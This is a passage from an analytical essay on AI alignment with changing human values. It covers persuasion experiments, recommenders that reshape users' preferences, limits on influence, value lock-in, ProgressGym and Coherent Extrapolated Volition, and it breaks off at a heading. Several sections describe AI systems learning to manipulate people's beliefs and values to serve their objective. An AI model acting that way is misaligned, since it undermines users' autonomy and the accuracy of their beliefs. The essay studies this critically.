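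The advantage seems to come from the amount of information. AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to the length and speed of a debater's messages, the systems made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI for two sessions. The accuracy of the claims made little difference. People who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up.

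A fourth experiment tested behaviour by letting each participant give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI system raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser from a firm that had collected for the charity for years.

When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. They also offered people another chance to donate about four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, and found no lasting effect from either the AI systems or the human persuaders. This fading is rather like what happens to Bob, who goes back to his old self when the system leaves him alone. It also gives a system that benefits from a changed opinion a reason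 to keep influencing the person. Nobody has yet shown whether repeated conversations would make such changes permanent, and Hackenburg and colleagues name this as a question for future research.

These results show more about whether AI systems can influence people than about whether they have an incentive to. The researchers told the chatbots to persuade, whereas the worry about Bob is that a system will learn to influence him without being asked. The participants were also paid to have a long conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, and they discussed policies, on which views may be easier to change than basic values. Still, Hackenburg and colleagues cite some research that is closer to Bob's case, including experiments in which AI systems talked people into and out of conspiracy beliefs, and work on how chatbots affect political attitudes when they haven't been prompted to persuade.

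Evidence on recommenders themselves is less direct. *Constructive Alignment* describes an experiment in which Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users and very slightly changed the emotions they expressed in their own posts. In another experiment, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American elections became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being, but they also followed the news less. That experiment measured the effect of using Facebook as a whole, so it can't separate the effect of the algorithm that ranks posts on polarisation from the effect of other users. Neither study shows a system learning to change people because doing so served its objective.

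### When a change is legitimate

Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, but she doesn't want to be nudged while she is tired. After exercising, she feels energetic and wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired, even though she knows she won't want it then. Her scores are the same as Bob's: 10 and −100 when tired, −100 and 100 when energetic.

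Most people would be much happier for the trainer to nudge Diana than for the recommender to convert Bob. But the two cases are mathematically identical, so any objective that depends only on the scores and how they change must yield the same policy for both. A designer could reply that the model omits whatever makes the cases different and should include it. Carroll and colleagues agree in principle, but they think a general-purpose system would meet too many such cases for anyone to anticipate what matters in each.

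The researcher Nora Ammann named this question in the title of a 2024 paper, *The Problem of Legitimate Value Change*. Bernard Williams's test helps with part of the problem. It disregards people's acceptance of a power if that power produced the acceptance through coercion. A recommender's influence is seldom coercive, but the reasoning extends to it fairly naturally. If the system made Bob into someone who approves of it, his approval is poor evidence that it treated him well. Unfortunately, the same reasoning also excludes Diana's gratitude to her trainer.

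The two cases do differ in other ways. Diana probably signed up for the trainer knowing what it would do, and nobody told Bob what his recommendations were for. She has been tired and energetic hundreds of times and can compare the two, whereas Bob has never been a conspiracy theorist, and once he becomes one he may misremember what he was like before. The trainer's nudge doesn't depend on Diana believing anything false. She could cancel the trainer as easily on an energetic day as on a tired one, while a converted Bob would see no reason to leave.

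None of these facts settles the matter in every case. It's reasonable to expect a fitness app to get prior consent, but a child starting school can't consent to the ways education will change her. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that adults face a similar problem when they decide whether to have a child, because they can't know beforehand what it will be like or what they will care about afterwards. Yet few parents conclude that somebody manipulated them. True beliefs don't guarantee that a change is legitimate either. A recommender could make a woman afraid of her neighbours by showing her nothing but accurate reports of local crime.

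Carroll and colleagues note that their model lets each version of a person score the system's actions but has no direct way to record what people think about being changed. Bob might be willing to have his politics changed by a good argument but furious to have them changed by a thousand short videos, even if he ended up with the same opinions. Economists and philosophers call such attitudes meta-preferences. A developer could ask people about their meta-preferences before the system has had much influence on the answers. But meta-preferences may change too, and a system that benefited from users being more permissive about influence would have an incentive to make them so.

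### Kanwal and Tran's limits on influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran start from the premise that AI systems will influence preferences whatever developers do. They would therefore have developers govern the whole path along which a person's preferences develop, which they call a trajectory, instead of trying to satisfy preferences at one point on it. In their account, preferences have four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments that make up a person's identity, and abstract values. The system tries to improve the person's well-being within five constraints:

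- Inner coherence. The system may create only a limited amount of conflict between the layers, for example by feeding an urge that undermines a commitment.
- Reflective endorsement. Looking back from the end of the period, the person should not have much to regret.
- Bounded influence. The person's preferences may move only so far, and so fast, from where they would have gone under some baseline.
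- Epistemic integrity. The system should not increase the factual errors on which the person's preferences depend.
- Empowerment under uncertainty. The less certain the system is about what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

This improves on a single score because a policy that passes one constraint may fail another. Converting Bob would pass reflective endorsement, since he is delighted with the result. Epistemic integrity should still rule it out, if someone can establish that the conspiracy theories are false. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that we can't rely on users to notice this themselves. The woman who grew afraid of her neighbours is a harder case, because each report she saw was accurate. To tell whether the system increased her errors, someone would have to measure her estimate of how common crime is.

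Kanwal and Tran also separate what the system does from how the designer sets up the interaction, such as how it frames choices and asks for feedback. This distinction is useful because a company could limit the interaction, for example by making messages shorter or slower, without first deciding which version of Bob to serve. When Hackenburg and colleagues made their chatbots write short messages at a human pace, the persuasive effect fell by about 4 points, even though the chatbots were given the same aim.

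The mathematics of bounded influence needs more work. At each time t, Kanwal and Tran measure the distance Δ(t) between the preferences expected with the system and those expected under the baseline. They then require

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t

Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on how far preferences may shift in a single step. As written, it limits the total distance from the baseline at any time, so a slow change would eventually exceed it just as a fast one would. The sum also counts a lasting change at every step. If a system helps a man lose his taste for cigarettes, and this moves him permanently 0.1 from the baseline, he uses up a budget of 10 after 100 steps. He could stay within it only by starting to want cigarettes again. They present their formulas as a sketch, and a limit on the change in Δ from one step to the next would come closer to what they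 describe.

### Who judges the trajectory

Somebody also has to choose the baseline, the two limits and the amount of regret to allow. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline might be minimal intervention for some systems and a human tutor for an educational one. They concede that comparing people with how they would have developed alone is inadequate where that development includes addiction, discrimination or violence. They also accept that the framework can't determine which changes are improvements without further value judgements, and see its purpose as making those judgements explicit.

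Kanwal and Tran's most direct answer is that the person at the end of the period should judge. This has the same weakness as final reward, because the system has had the whole period to influence the judge. The judgment also depends on when the period ends, as they acknowledge. Bob might be content with his life at fifty and bitter about it at seventy. Asking the person at the start avoids the system's influence but risks lock-in. Asking the company that runs the system is worse than either, since the company may earn more from some versions of its users than others.

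Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to treat someone whose preferences change. Teachers, doctors and friends influence what others want. But parents, colleagues and inspectors watch a teacher's work, and her pupils have other teachers, so no one person has to be the final judge of her influence. The same could be true of a recommender. Users could say in advance which kinds of influence they accept, and later review what happened. Independent researchers could check whether the system had made people's beliefs less accurate, and could compare its users with a similar group who didn't use it, as in the Facebook experiment.

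Each of these checks relies on people the system has not shaped, or on a time before it shaped them. A company with a new recommender can create a comparison group by withholding the recommender from some people for a few months. If AI systems everywhere pursued one goal for several generations, no such group would be left.

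## Fixing the values of one period

A goal that lasted for generations would also preserve whatever moral mistakes people were making when developers measured their preferences. Suppose someone in 1800 had trained an AI system on American opinion. The census that year counted nearly 900,000 enslaved people. The annotators would almost certainly have been free, and many of them would have preferred an answer that defended slavery to one that condemned it. Most would also have thought it natural that a married woman could own almost nothing in her own name. A system that had learned these preferences accurately and kept them as its goals would still be enforcing them today.

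The philosopher Evan Williams gives two arguments for this in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015). The first is that nearly every past society did something terrible that most of its members accepted, so it would be surprising if ours were the exception. The second, which doesn't depend on history, is that a society can go badly wrong about animals, prisoners, foreigners and much else, and has to be right about all of them. If there were ten such questions and a society had an independent 90% chance of being right about each, its chance of being right about all ten would be 0.9^10, or about 35%.

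William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) gives the best-known account of value lock-in. One of his examples is Confucianism, which Chinese emperors kept as their official doctrine for most of two thousand years before people eventually abandoned it. MacAskill worries that advanced AI could preserve a set of values for far longer, because software can copy itself exactly and need not die. He also argues that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable, so we can't assume that moral errors correct themselves.

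A survey of preferences in 1800 would have gone wrong partly because it would have excluded enslaved people. They already knew that slavery was wrong, and including them would have produced a better goal. But a developer would have needed unusual moral views for the time to include them, and a wider survey would not have corrected errors that nearly everyone shared.

### By what standard is it progress?

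One reply is that when we call these changes "progress", we judge the past by our own values. Even if values had drifted at random for two centuries, those of 1900 would still tend to be closer to ours than those of 1800, and we might well call the drift an improvement.

The philosopher Ruth Macklin tried to meet this challenge in 1977 by stating a standard openly. On her account, one era is morally ahead of another if it tolerates less human suffering and recognises the worth and autonomy of human beings more fully. A sceptic can reject that standard but ought to say what is wrong with it. People in 1800 also failed to meet some of their own standards. Thomas Jefferson, who thought no generation had a right to bind the next, called slavery a moral depravity, yet enslaved more than 600 people over his lifetime. Slavery's defenders also relied on false claims about the abilities of Africans.

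The argument from history also works without assuming that values have improved over time. It assumes only that ours could be seriously mistaken. Someone who thinks that no period's values are better than any other's can reject even that assumption, but then has no reason to fix ours in particular.

### Later values may be worse

France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, but Napoleon restored it in 1802 and it lasted until 1848. Fixing abolition as a permanent goal in 1795 might have spared several hundred thousand people more than forty years of slavery. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) that concern for outsiders depends on favourable conditions, and that people who feel threatened tend to lose it. If today's values are unusually good and fragile, there is a case for protecting them while we can.

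This is a serious reply, but someone deciding when to fix a goal can't easily tell whether the values of her time are an advance, like France's abolition of slavery in 1794, or a decline, like its restoration in 1802. Napoleon's officials thought they were correcting a mistake when they restored it. France could also abolish slavery a second time because the law of 1802 was not permanent. The reply is strongest where a decline would prevent recovery, for example if a dictator used AI systems to end all opposition. That risk would justify entrenching people's ability to object and change course, which is much less than entrenching a complete set of goals.

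Even a short list of fixed limits can contain the errors of its time. In 1800 American law made it an offence to shelter someone who had escaped from slavery, so a system bound by the lawfulness limit in Kazeev and Phan's *Position* would have refused to help. People would need to be able to change such limits as well as challenge them.

### Nine centuries of text

If developers should not fix today's values, perhaps they could train systems whose values change as people's do, or a little sooner. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call this progress alignment and offer data, models and tests for it in *ProgressGym*.

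The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, including books, newspapers and legal documents. They then trained two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 model further on the text of each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. The 18 models stand in for the people of each period. To compare them, the researchers asked each model 5,104 moral questions and summarised its answers as a list of 19 numbers, covering matters such as deception and loyalty to one's group. They measured the similarity between two models as the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction.

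These stand-ins are not very medieval. Llama 3 was trained on the modern internet before it was trained on the old texts, and the researchers used another modern model to clean those texts and put them into modern English. When they asked the larger thirteenth-century model about God and the King, it replied that "in many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God." This sounds more like an encyclopedia entry than the view of someone living under Henry III. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models had limited success in reflecting historical trends, and that the texts are overwhelmingly English.

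### Following, predicting and co-evolving

Each of the three tests moves through history one century at a time. At each step, the AI system being tested learns from the answers preferred by that century's model.

- PG-Follow rewards keeping up. The score is the similarity between the AI system and the current century's model, added up over the steps, with a maximum of 8.
- PG-Predict rewards being ahead. It compares the AI system with every century and gives later ones more weight, with a maximum of 45.
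- PG-Coevolve adds influence on people. A simulated person learns from the next century's model and from the AI system, and the test scores the person by the PG-Predict rule, again out of 45.

The extra weight on later centuries comes from this formula:

U = Σₙ Σₘ max over k ≥ m of similarity(century k, AI at step n)

For each century m, the test finds the AI system's highest similarity to any century from m onwards, then adds up these values. Suppose there are only three centuries. A system whose similarities to them are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, from earliest to latest, scores 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.5 = 2.1. A system with the same similarities in reverse order scores 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.7, because its highest similarity is to the last century and so counts every time.

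The simplest baseline method retrains the AI system on each century's preferences as they arrive. The others train it on forecast preferences. If people preferred answer A last century (recorded as −1) and answer B this century (+1), a straight line through the two points gives (2 × 1) − (−1) = 3 for the next century. The researchers treat this as a strong preference for B and include the comparison three times in the training data. A more elaborate version fits a curve to three centuries of preferences and forecasts two centuries ahead.

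The table shows results for direct preference optimisation, with each century's training building on the last.

| Method | Follow (of 8) | Predict (of 45) | Co-evolve (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on current preferences | 7.03 | 31.68 | 36.65 |
| Straight-line forecast, one century ahead | 6.95 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
| Curved forecast, two centuries ahead | 6.68 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

Forecasting did slightly worse than keeping up, even on the test of prediction, and only the curved forecast helped in the co-evolution test. With RLHF, the curved forecast did best at both following and predicting, but its scores were lower than the best in the table. Repeated training could destroy a model's ability to follow instructions, so some RLHF runs failed badly, and one scored 0.58 out of 8. The researchers used only the smaller models and call the results exploratory. High scores may also be easier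 to get than they look, because the models of all nine centuries gave similar answers to some groups of questions.

The co-evolution test is meant to capture how people and AI systems influence each other, but in the published pseudocode the AI system learns from the historical model and never from the simulated person it has influenced. If the code works the same way, the test measures how an AI system changes people but not how those changes then affect the system.

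### Whatever came later

Qiu and colleagues call their approach value-neutral because it assumes no particular direction of moral progress. But it does assume that later is better, since its "measure of progress" is resemblance to later centuries. A year-by-year version of the test, applied to French history, would have counted Napoleon's law of 1802 as an advance on the abolition of slavery in 1794. The random drift that the sceptic imagined would also count as progress.

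The series also ends in the present century, so the best any system can do is reach twenty-first-century values early. A developer who wants to improve on those values has no model of the twenty-second century to compare with. A forecast can strengthen a trend already in the data, but Qiu and colleagues admit that it can't easily supply new moral concepts, which they think have often driven progress. They suggest that AI systems might help by doing moral philosophy. Even if a forecast of what people will value in 2100 were accurate, those people would not have agreed to its use in setting AI systems' goals.

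The tests still have a more modest use. A developer who claims that her system adapts to changing values could run PG-Follow to check whether repeated retraining breaks it.

### An assistant that remembers who you were

Few later researchers seem to have used the tests, but interest in changing values has grown. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) groups ProgressGym with methods that evaluate how well a system satisfies people over a course of events instead of one output at a time. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that alignment researchers have mostly looked for risks visible at a single moment, and calls for data on users over longer periods. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studies how people's moral preferences vary over time and asks which of a person's preferences a system should follow when they change.

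The most developed successor is a mathematical model from Google DeepMind. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, give every person an assistant that learns her values from her past behaviour and, by acting on what it has learned, pulls her back towards them. At each step:

- her values change by α(M − V) + w(E − V)
- the assistant's picture of them changes by λ(V − M)

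V is what the person values, M is the assistant's picture of V, and E is the values that would serve her best in current conditions. α is the assistant's influence, λ is how quickly it learns, and w is how quickly she adapts by herself. If conditions change at a steady rate, she ends up (α + λ) / (λw) steps behind them.

With w at 0.05 and no influence from the assistant, she is 20 steps behind. If α and λ are both 0.1, she is 40 steps behind. If the assistant learns five times faster, she is 24 steps behind, because its picture of her is less out of date. In a simulation with a sudden, extreme change in conditions, people whose assistants strongly influenced them stayed badly adapted. They also kept using the assistants heavily, because each person and her assistant still agreed.

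Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but it measures how far the assistant pulls people towards their past selves, so the finding that a higher α is worse largely follows from the definition. The model also assumes a correct set of values, E, that people can fall behind, which in effect rewards fitting in. An abolitionist in Virginia in 1800 would have counted as badly adapted. The researchers say that they make no ethical claims and that resisting society may sometimes be a moral necessity, but the model cannot represent someone whose values differ from society's because hers are right.

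### Counting the same evidence twice

In that model, each assistant learns from one person, whereas commercial developers train one AI model on data from many people, who then all consult it. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) ask whether this loop could lead a whole population to settle on a false belief. Qiu had also led the work on ProgressGym.

Suppose 100 people want to know how deep a lake is. Every day, each person takes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement and tells a chatbot what she now believes. The chatbot combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it includes her own earlier belief, and becomes more confident. The chatbot then treats her greater confidence as new information. Both the person and the chatbot have counted the same measurements twice, and they do so again the next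 day.

In the formal version there are N agents, one model and N − 1 users. Each has a belief with a precision, which is 1 divided by the variance and represents confidence. A trust weight is the share of someone else's stated precision that an agent accepts. The model gives each user a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the model a weight of λ₂. Users don't talk to one another. The outcome depends on whether the loop amplifies confidence, and the threshold is:

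(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1

A hundred users and one model reach the threshold when both trust weights are 0.1. If each user starts with one unit of confidence, the model accepts a tenth of each user's confidence, for a total of 100 × 0.1 = 10 units. Each user then accepts a tenth of the model's 10 units, so she gets back the 1 unit she put in. At or below the threshold, beliefs reach the truth in the end, although at the threshold itself people become overconfident on the way.

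Raising both weights to 0.11 makes the product 1.21, so confidence grows by 21% on every round trip. After 50 round trips it has grown almost 14,000-fold, while new measurements add to it only at a steady rate. By then a new measurement hardly affects what anyone believes. Qiu and colleagues prove that above the threshold the probability of converging on the true value is zero.

This is less alarming than it sounds, because the theorem rules out reaching exactly the right answer but doesn't establish how wrong the group will be. The model's equations imply that with 100 users and weights of 0.11, the error in the final belief is typically about 3% of the error in one measurement. If one person's measurement is usually out by a metre, the group will lock in a depth that is wrong by about three centimetres.

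The error is small because the model assumes that people's mistakes are independent and so mostly cancel out. Moral mistakes in 1800 were largely shared, and averaging the views of a hundred people with the same prejudice reproduces it. The loop would do the most harm if everyone started with the same error and better evidence arrived later, because they would already be too confident to learn much from it. The theorem doesn't cover that case, but it explains why the later evidence would have so little effect.

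Having hundreds of millions of users also doesn't necessarily push a model past the threshold. If the model takes a plain average, each user gets a weight of 1 / (N − 1), and the condition for lock-in becomes λ₂ > 1, which means that users must trust the model more than they trust themselves. Qiu and colleagues note that trust tends to shrink as groups grow, and that a poll of five million people may sway someone less than a talk with five friends. They leave open how much fact-checking, and abilities that models acquire without human data, would weaken the loop.

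### One hundred simulated believers

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play 100 people with opinions on a topic taken from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for young people. It also played an authority whom the simulated people consulted. These people were told that the authority had expertise, but its opinions came from the group. Another model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

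Opinions converged on all four topics. One run started with two opposing camps and an average near the middle of the scale. After 200 rounds, nearly everyone was close to 0.9. The researchers report that every run ended near one extreme or the other.

Some of this comes from the prompts. The authority was told to choose one of the group's existing beliefs, which makes it easy for minority opinions to disappear and hard for new ones to appear. The simulated people were told to take an unambiguous stance and not to call the issue complex. Nobody received outside evidence. A language model also picked the endpoints that define "extreme", and in some cases the simulated people moved to a milder position, such as from blaming Donald Trump for stupid public debate to blaming society, politics and the media.

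Language models may also converge regardless of the roles they play. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) tested groups of models that responded only to one another's output. Across 73 conditions, their vocabulary kept growing while the meaning of what they wrote converged. The paper suggests the models' past output reinforces whatever ideas already dominate. If so, the 100 agents might have agreed without any special trust in an authority. People also learn from friends, newspapers and events, so a human population could behave quite differently.

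### What WildChat users talked about

The evidence from real people comes from WildChat, a record of conversations on a site that offered access to OpenAI's models. Qiu and colleagues used about 838,000 conversations from 167,000 users over a year. They removed nearly 98,000 that looked automated, then used language models to extract the concepts users mentioned. Their main tests covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

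They sorted all the concepts into a tree, with narrow topics inside broader ones. To measure diversity, they took pairs of concepts from users' messages and found the smallest branch that contained both. If the branches are usually small, users are talking about similar things. Scores range from 0 for identical concepts to 1 for unrelated ones.

If people's ideas were narrowing, diversity should fall over time. It did among GPT-4 users, but among users of GPT-3.5, the cheaper model, the diversity of value-related concepts rose, with a significant increase on three of the six measures. The researchers suggest that people may have been discovering more uses for the chatbot. Diversity also fell with use among the heaviest users and rose among light users, although light users who found the chatbot unhelpful may have stopped using it.

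The second test looked at the dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, presumably one trained on more recent human data. Most other influences on users change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on those dates would suggest that the new version caused it. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches. On one alternative measure, it bent upwards at one switch, though this result fell just short of statistical significance. A further analysis followed individual heavy users and controlled for differences such as language and habits. All six measures suggested a loss of diversity after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the result on the main measure was not.

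A drop on the date of an update shows that something about the update mattered, but not what, because a new version differs from the old one in many ways. It might handle code better and attract more programmers' questions, or refuse more political ones. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred. They also don't know whether OpenAI trained its models on these particular conversations, which they treat as typical of ChatGPT use. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that users in a later and larger WildChat collection differed from users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, and warned that results from WildChat may not apply to the average person.

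The measure also records which subjects people mention, not what they believe about them. A thousand students who write to a chatbot about abortion may hold very different views on it, while a group of friends who share the same views may discuss a hundred subjects.

Nobody appears to have replicated the chat-log result, but related evidence makes some narrowing plausible. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reviews studies in which language models produced less varied text than people do, and others in which people who used the models became more alike. It presents a feedback loop as possible, but the studies it reviews most often attribute the models' narrowness to post-training, the stage that includes RLHF. A model narrowed by post-training could make its users more alike even if it were never trained on their data again. Qiu and colleagues think that AI companies could settle the question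 with randomised experiments on their own users, and that outside researchers could run smaller ones with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies.

### From the depth of a lake to the wrongness of slavery

The theorem is about an unknown quantity that has a true value, such as the depth of a lake. Qiu and colleagues extend their hypothesis to slavery and racism by saying that a population may converge on harmful beliefs where there is no objective truth. The theorem doesn't prove this, because no one in the model is measuring how harmful a belief is.

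Someone could extend the theorem from factual beliefs to values by arguing that there are moral facts and that people's moral judgements roughly measure them. The proof would then carry over if people's errors were independent, but errors in moral judgement mostly are not. A less ambitious argument would be that values often depend on factual beliefs, to which the theorem applies directly. For example, if a population became certain that some group of people felt less pain, it would probably treat them worse.

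Double counting matters for legitimacy even if there are no moral facts. Suppose a company's model persuades people to support a goal, and the company then records their approval and cites it as a mandate. The approval may be sincere and the goal may be good, but the company has counted its own influence as public support. This objection is close to Bernard Williams's, and it doesn't depend on anyone having made a factual mistake.

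A fall in the diversity of people's values is a poor sign of trouble. In 1800 people openly disagreed about slavery, and today hardly anyone defends it. That change was one of the clearest moral improvements in history, but the measures used on WildChat or on the simulated believers could have recorded it as a loss of diversity. Such agreement would be dangerous if people were unable to reconsider it. Testing whether they can would require presenting them with new evidence or a good opposing argument and seeing whether any of them change their minds.

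## Coherent Extrapolated Volition: aiming at idealised preferences

Giving people new evidence and letting them argue about it takes years. A sufficiently capable AI system might be able to predict what they would conclude and act on those conclusions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations to work on AI safety, proposed this as the goal for a superintelligent machine in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). People usually call his proposal CEV.

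Under CEV, an AI system would act on humanity's idealised preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act only where those preferences agree.

Yudkowsky introduces the idea with an example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Anyone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. There is a sense in which Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. Extrapolating it is easy here because Fred lacks only one fact. Working out what he would want a superintelligent machine to do is much harder, because he would have to learn for years before he could consider the question, and he might become a rather different person on the way.

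### What each condition is for

Yudkowsky calls his definition poetic, but each phrase in it deals with a particular problem.

| Condition | Problem it addresses | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Knew more | Mistakes of fact | Fred asks for the empty box |
| Thought faster | Poor reasoning | Someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes, when a week's thought would reveal a simple one |
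| Were more the people we wished we were | Desires that people disown | Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing |
| Had grown up farther together | Conclusions that people would reach only in isolation | The machine models people influencing one another, not each person in a padded cell |
| Converges rather than diverges | Guessing at decisions people haven't made | Where predictions scatter, the machine leaves the options open |
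| Wishes cohere rather than interfere | Acting for some people against others | A strong, settled wish of 10% of people may outweigh a weak, muddled wish of 60% |
| Extrapolated as we wish | Counting desires that people want left out | The machine first asks which of Fred's desires he would want it to include |
| Interpreted as we wish | Errors in the designers' definition | The machine can rewrite or replace the whole procedure |

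Developers can already use a weak version of the first condition by asking people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false. *Position* calls this an improvement on ordinary ratings, but only a partial one, because people's existing beliefs can still bias their answers.

Yudkowsky also distinguishes extrapolations by distance. A person would readily agree with a short-distance extrapolation of their wishes, would need a long education to accept a medium-distance one, and could make no sense of a long-distance one. The more distant a predicted wish is, the less the machine should rely on it, especially as a reason to do things rather than prevent them. If there were an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand, the machine should stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but it shouldn't fill their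 lives with them.

Within two days of writing this, Yudkowsky decided against fixing such rules at the start, because they could make it too hard for people to agree on better ones. He then described CEV as only an "initial dynamic", a first procedure for finding out what humanity would like to replace it with. Humanity might choose a constitution, a different machine or nothing at all.

CEV is therefore less rigid than most permanent goals, but it could still lead to one. Yudkowsky guesses that the replacement would include a bill of rights, which might bind every later system "forever, even if we change our minds later." The bill would be based on the extrapolated wishes of the people alive when the machine first ran.

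### Choosing a method instead of a goal

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this strategy indirect normativity. Designers who doubt their own values specify a method for working out what the machine should aim at, and the machine applies it. CEV is the best-known example. Bostrom also considered telling the machine to do whatever is morally right, which would work only if there are moral facts to find. He considered combining the two as well, so that the machine follows CEV within the limits of what is morally permissible.

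Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's later account of the idea, gives the example of ancient Greeks building a superintelligent machine. If they had programmed in their own values, it might have pursued glorious deaths in battle forever. It would have been better to program the machine to work out what they would value if they knew more and had heard more arguments. This approach avoids the main weakness of ProgressGym, which treats later values as better. Under CEV, Napoleon's restoration of slavery would count as progress only if people would have supported it after learning more and understanding themselves better.

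CEV also gives designers a fairly good answer to the charge that they are imposing their own values. Yudkowsky says that if al-Qaeda programmers were building such a machine and sincerely feared making a mistake, he would advise them to extrapolate everyone's wishes rather than write in their own creed. He thinks he should take the same advice, and that the programmers don't deserve a bigger vote than anyone else.

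Philosophers had already used idealised preferences to explain what is good for a single person. Richard Brandt argued in 1979 that a person's rational desires are those that would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. In 1986 Peter Railton identified a person's good with what a fully informed and rational version of him would want his actual self to want. Railton's phrasing allows for the two selves having different needs. For example, a woman going to the cinema should look up when the film starts, but her informed self already knows and has no desire to look it up.

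Loeb (1995) traces the appeal of these full-information theories to the intuitions that what is good for someone must be connected to what could motivate her, and that her informed motives are better than her uninformed ones. A theory that lists the goods of life may leave out the first, and one that counts whatever she now wants as good for her leaves out the second.

### One adviser, many lives

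The philosopher David Sobel objected in 1994 that a person has too many informed selves. Her informed self at thirty may give different advice from her informed self at sixty, and there is no obvious reason to prefer either.

A single adviser would also struggle to judge all the lives she might lead. Sobel argued that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one may leave a person unable to judge another fairly. Someone who has spent twenty years in a monastery can't then experience a career in politics as a person who never took vows would. Sobel considered having the adviser live every life in turn, forget each one before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life from that position may be quite unlike living it, and the process might drive the adviser mad. She might also find ordinary human life so limited compared with her own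 that she advised her actual self to die.

Rosati (1995) describes the standpoint these theories need as a bird's-eye view from which a person could survey all her possible lives. But people value things from a particular point of view. Murphy (1999) reports Sobel's argument that the limits full information removes play a large part in how people value things at all.

In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author who posted as crazy88 reply that philosophers needed theories that gave the right answer in every case because they were trying to define a person's good, whereas CEV only has to find out roughly what people value. Muehlhauser and crazy88 suggest simulating many versions of a person, from different ages and along different paths, and having them vote and trade like a parliament. No member has to live every life, so none needs to undergo the amnesia,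 but none can compare all the lives either. Somebody also has to choose the members, and if most paths lead to madness, choosing at random would produce a parliament made up mostly of mad members.

In the discussion below the essay, Yudkowsky added that living a life doesn't always make someone a better judge of it. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think taking heroin was an excellent idea, and he doesn't want that opinion to count. He is surely right, but the designer then has to decide which experiences inform people and which corrupt them.

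These objections hardly matter for many choices. Every informed version of a thirsty man, for example, would tell him not to drink bleach. The objections matter much more when the choice is between whole ways of life, as it would be for an AI system given a goal for the next few centuries.

### The same two years in a different order

The order in which people learn things can also change their conclusions, because experience changes what they care about as well as what they believe. If they only learned facts and reasoned perfectly, the order wouldn't matter. For example, multiplying the odds of a claim by 3 after one discovery and by ½ after another gives 1.5 times the original odds in either order.

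Suppose Leila is undecided about whether AI systems or people should make most public decisions. She cares equally about good results and about self-government, so the weight she gives self-government is 0.5. She would choose people if it were higher and AI systems if it were lower. She plans to spend one year on a town council and another in a hospital that incompetent officials have nearly ruined. The council year moves her weight 60% of the way towards 1, and the hospital year moves it 60% of the way towards 0:

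new weight = old weight + 0.6 × (1 or 0 − old weight)

| Order | Weight after the first year | Weight after the second year | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council, then hospital | 0.80 | 0.32 | AI systems should decide |
| Hospital, then council | 0.20 | 0.68 | People should decide |

Leila has the same two experiences in each case and believes nothing false. In this example the second year has more influence. If the first year instead made her less open to the second, so that the second moved her only 20% of the way, she would end at 0.64 or 0.36. Each verdict would be reversed, but it would still depend on the order of the two years.

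Averaging the two orders gives 0.5, which is where she started. Yudkowsky would call this result "spread", meaning that the extrapolation doesn't settle on one answer, and he would have the machine leave the question open. This is a good reply if the machine tries both orders. If it put everyone like Leila through the council year first, it would find complete agreement that AI systems should decide, but only because of the order it used.

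Agreement among extrapolated people is therefore good evidence only if different reasonable orders of learning produce the same agreement. Yudkowsky lets the machine apply his conditions in a second order only if the first produces no agreement, because he wants to stop designers from searching for an answer that suits them. But a machine that stopped at the first agreement would never test whether another order led to a different one.

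### Starting from people today

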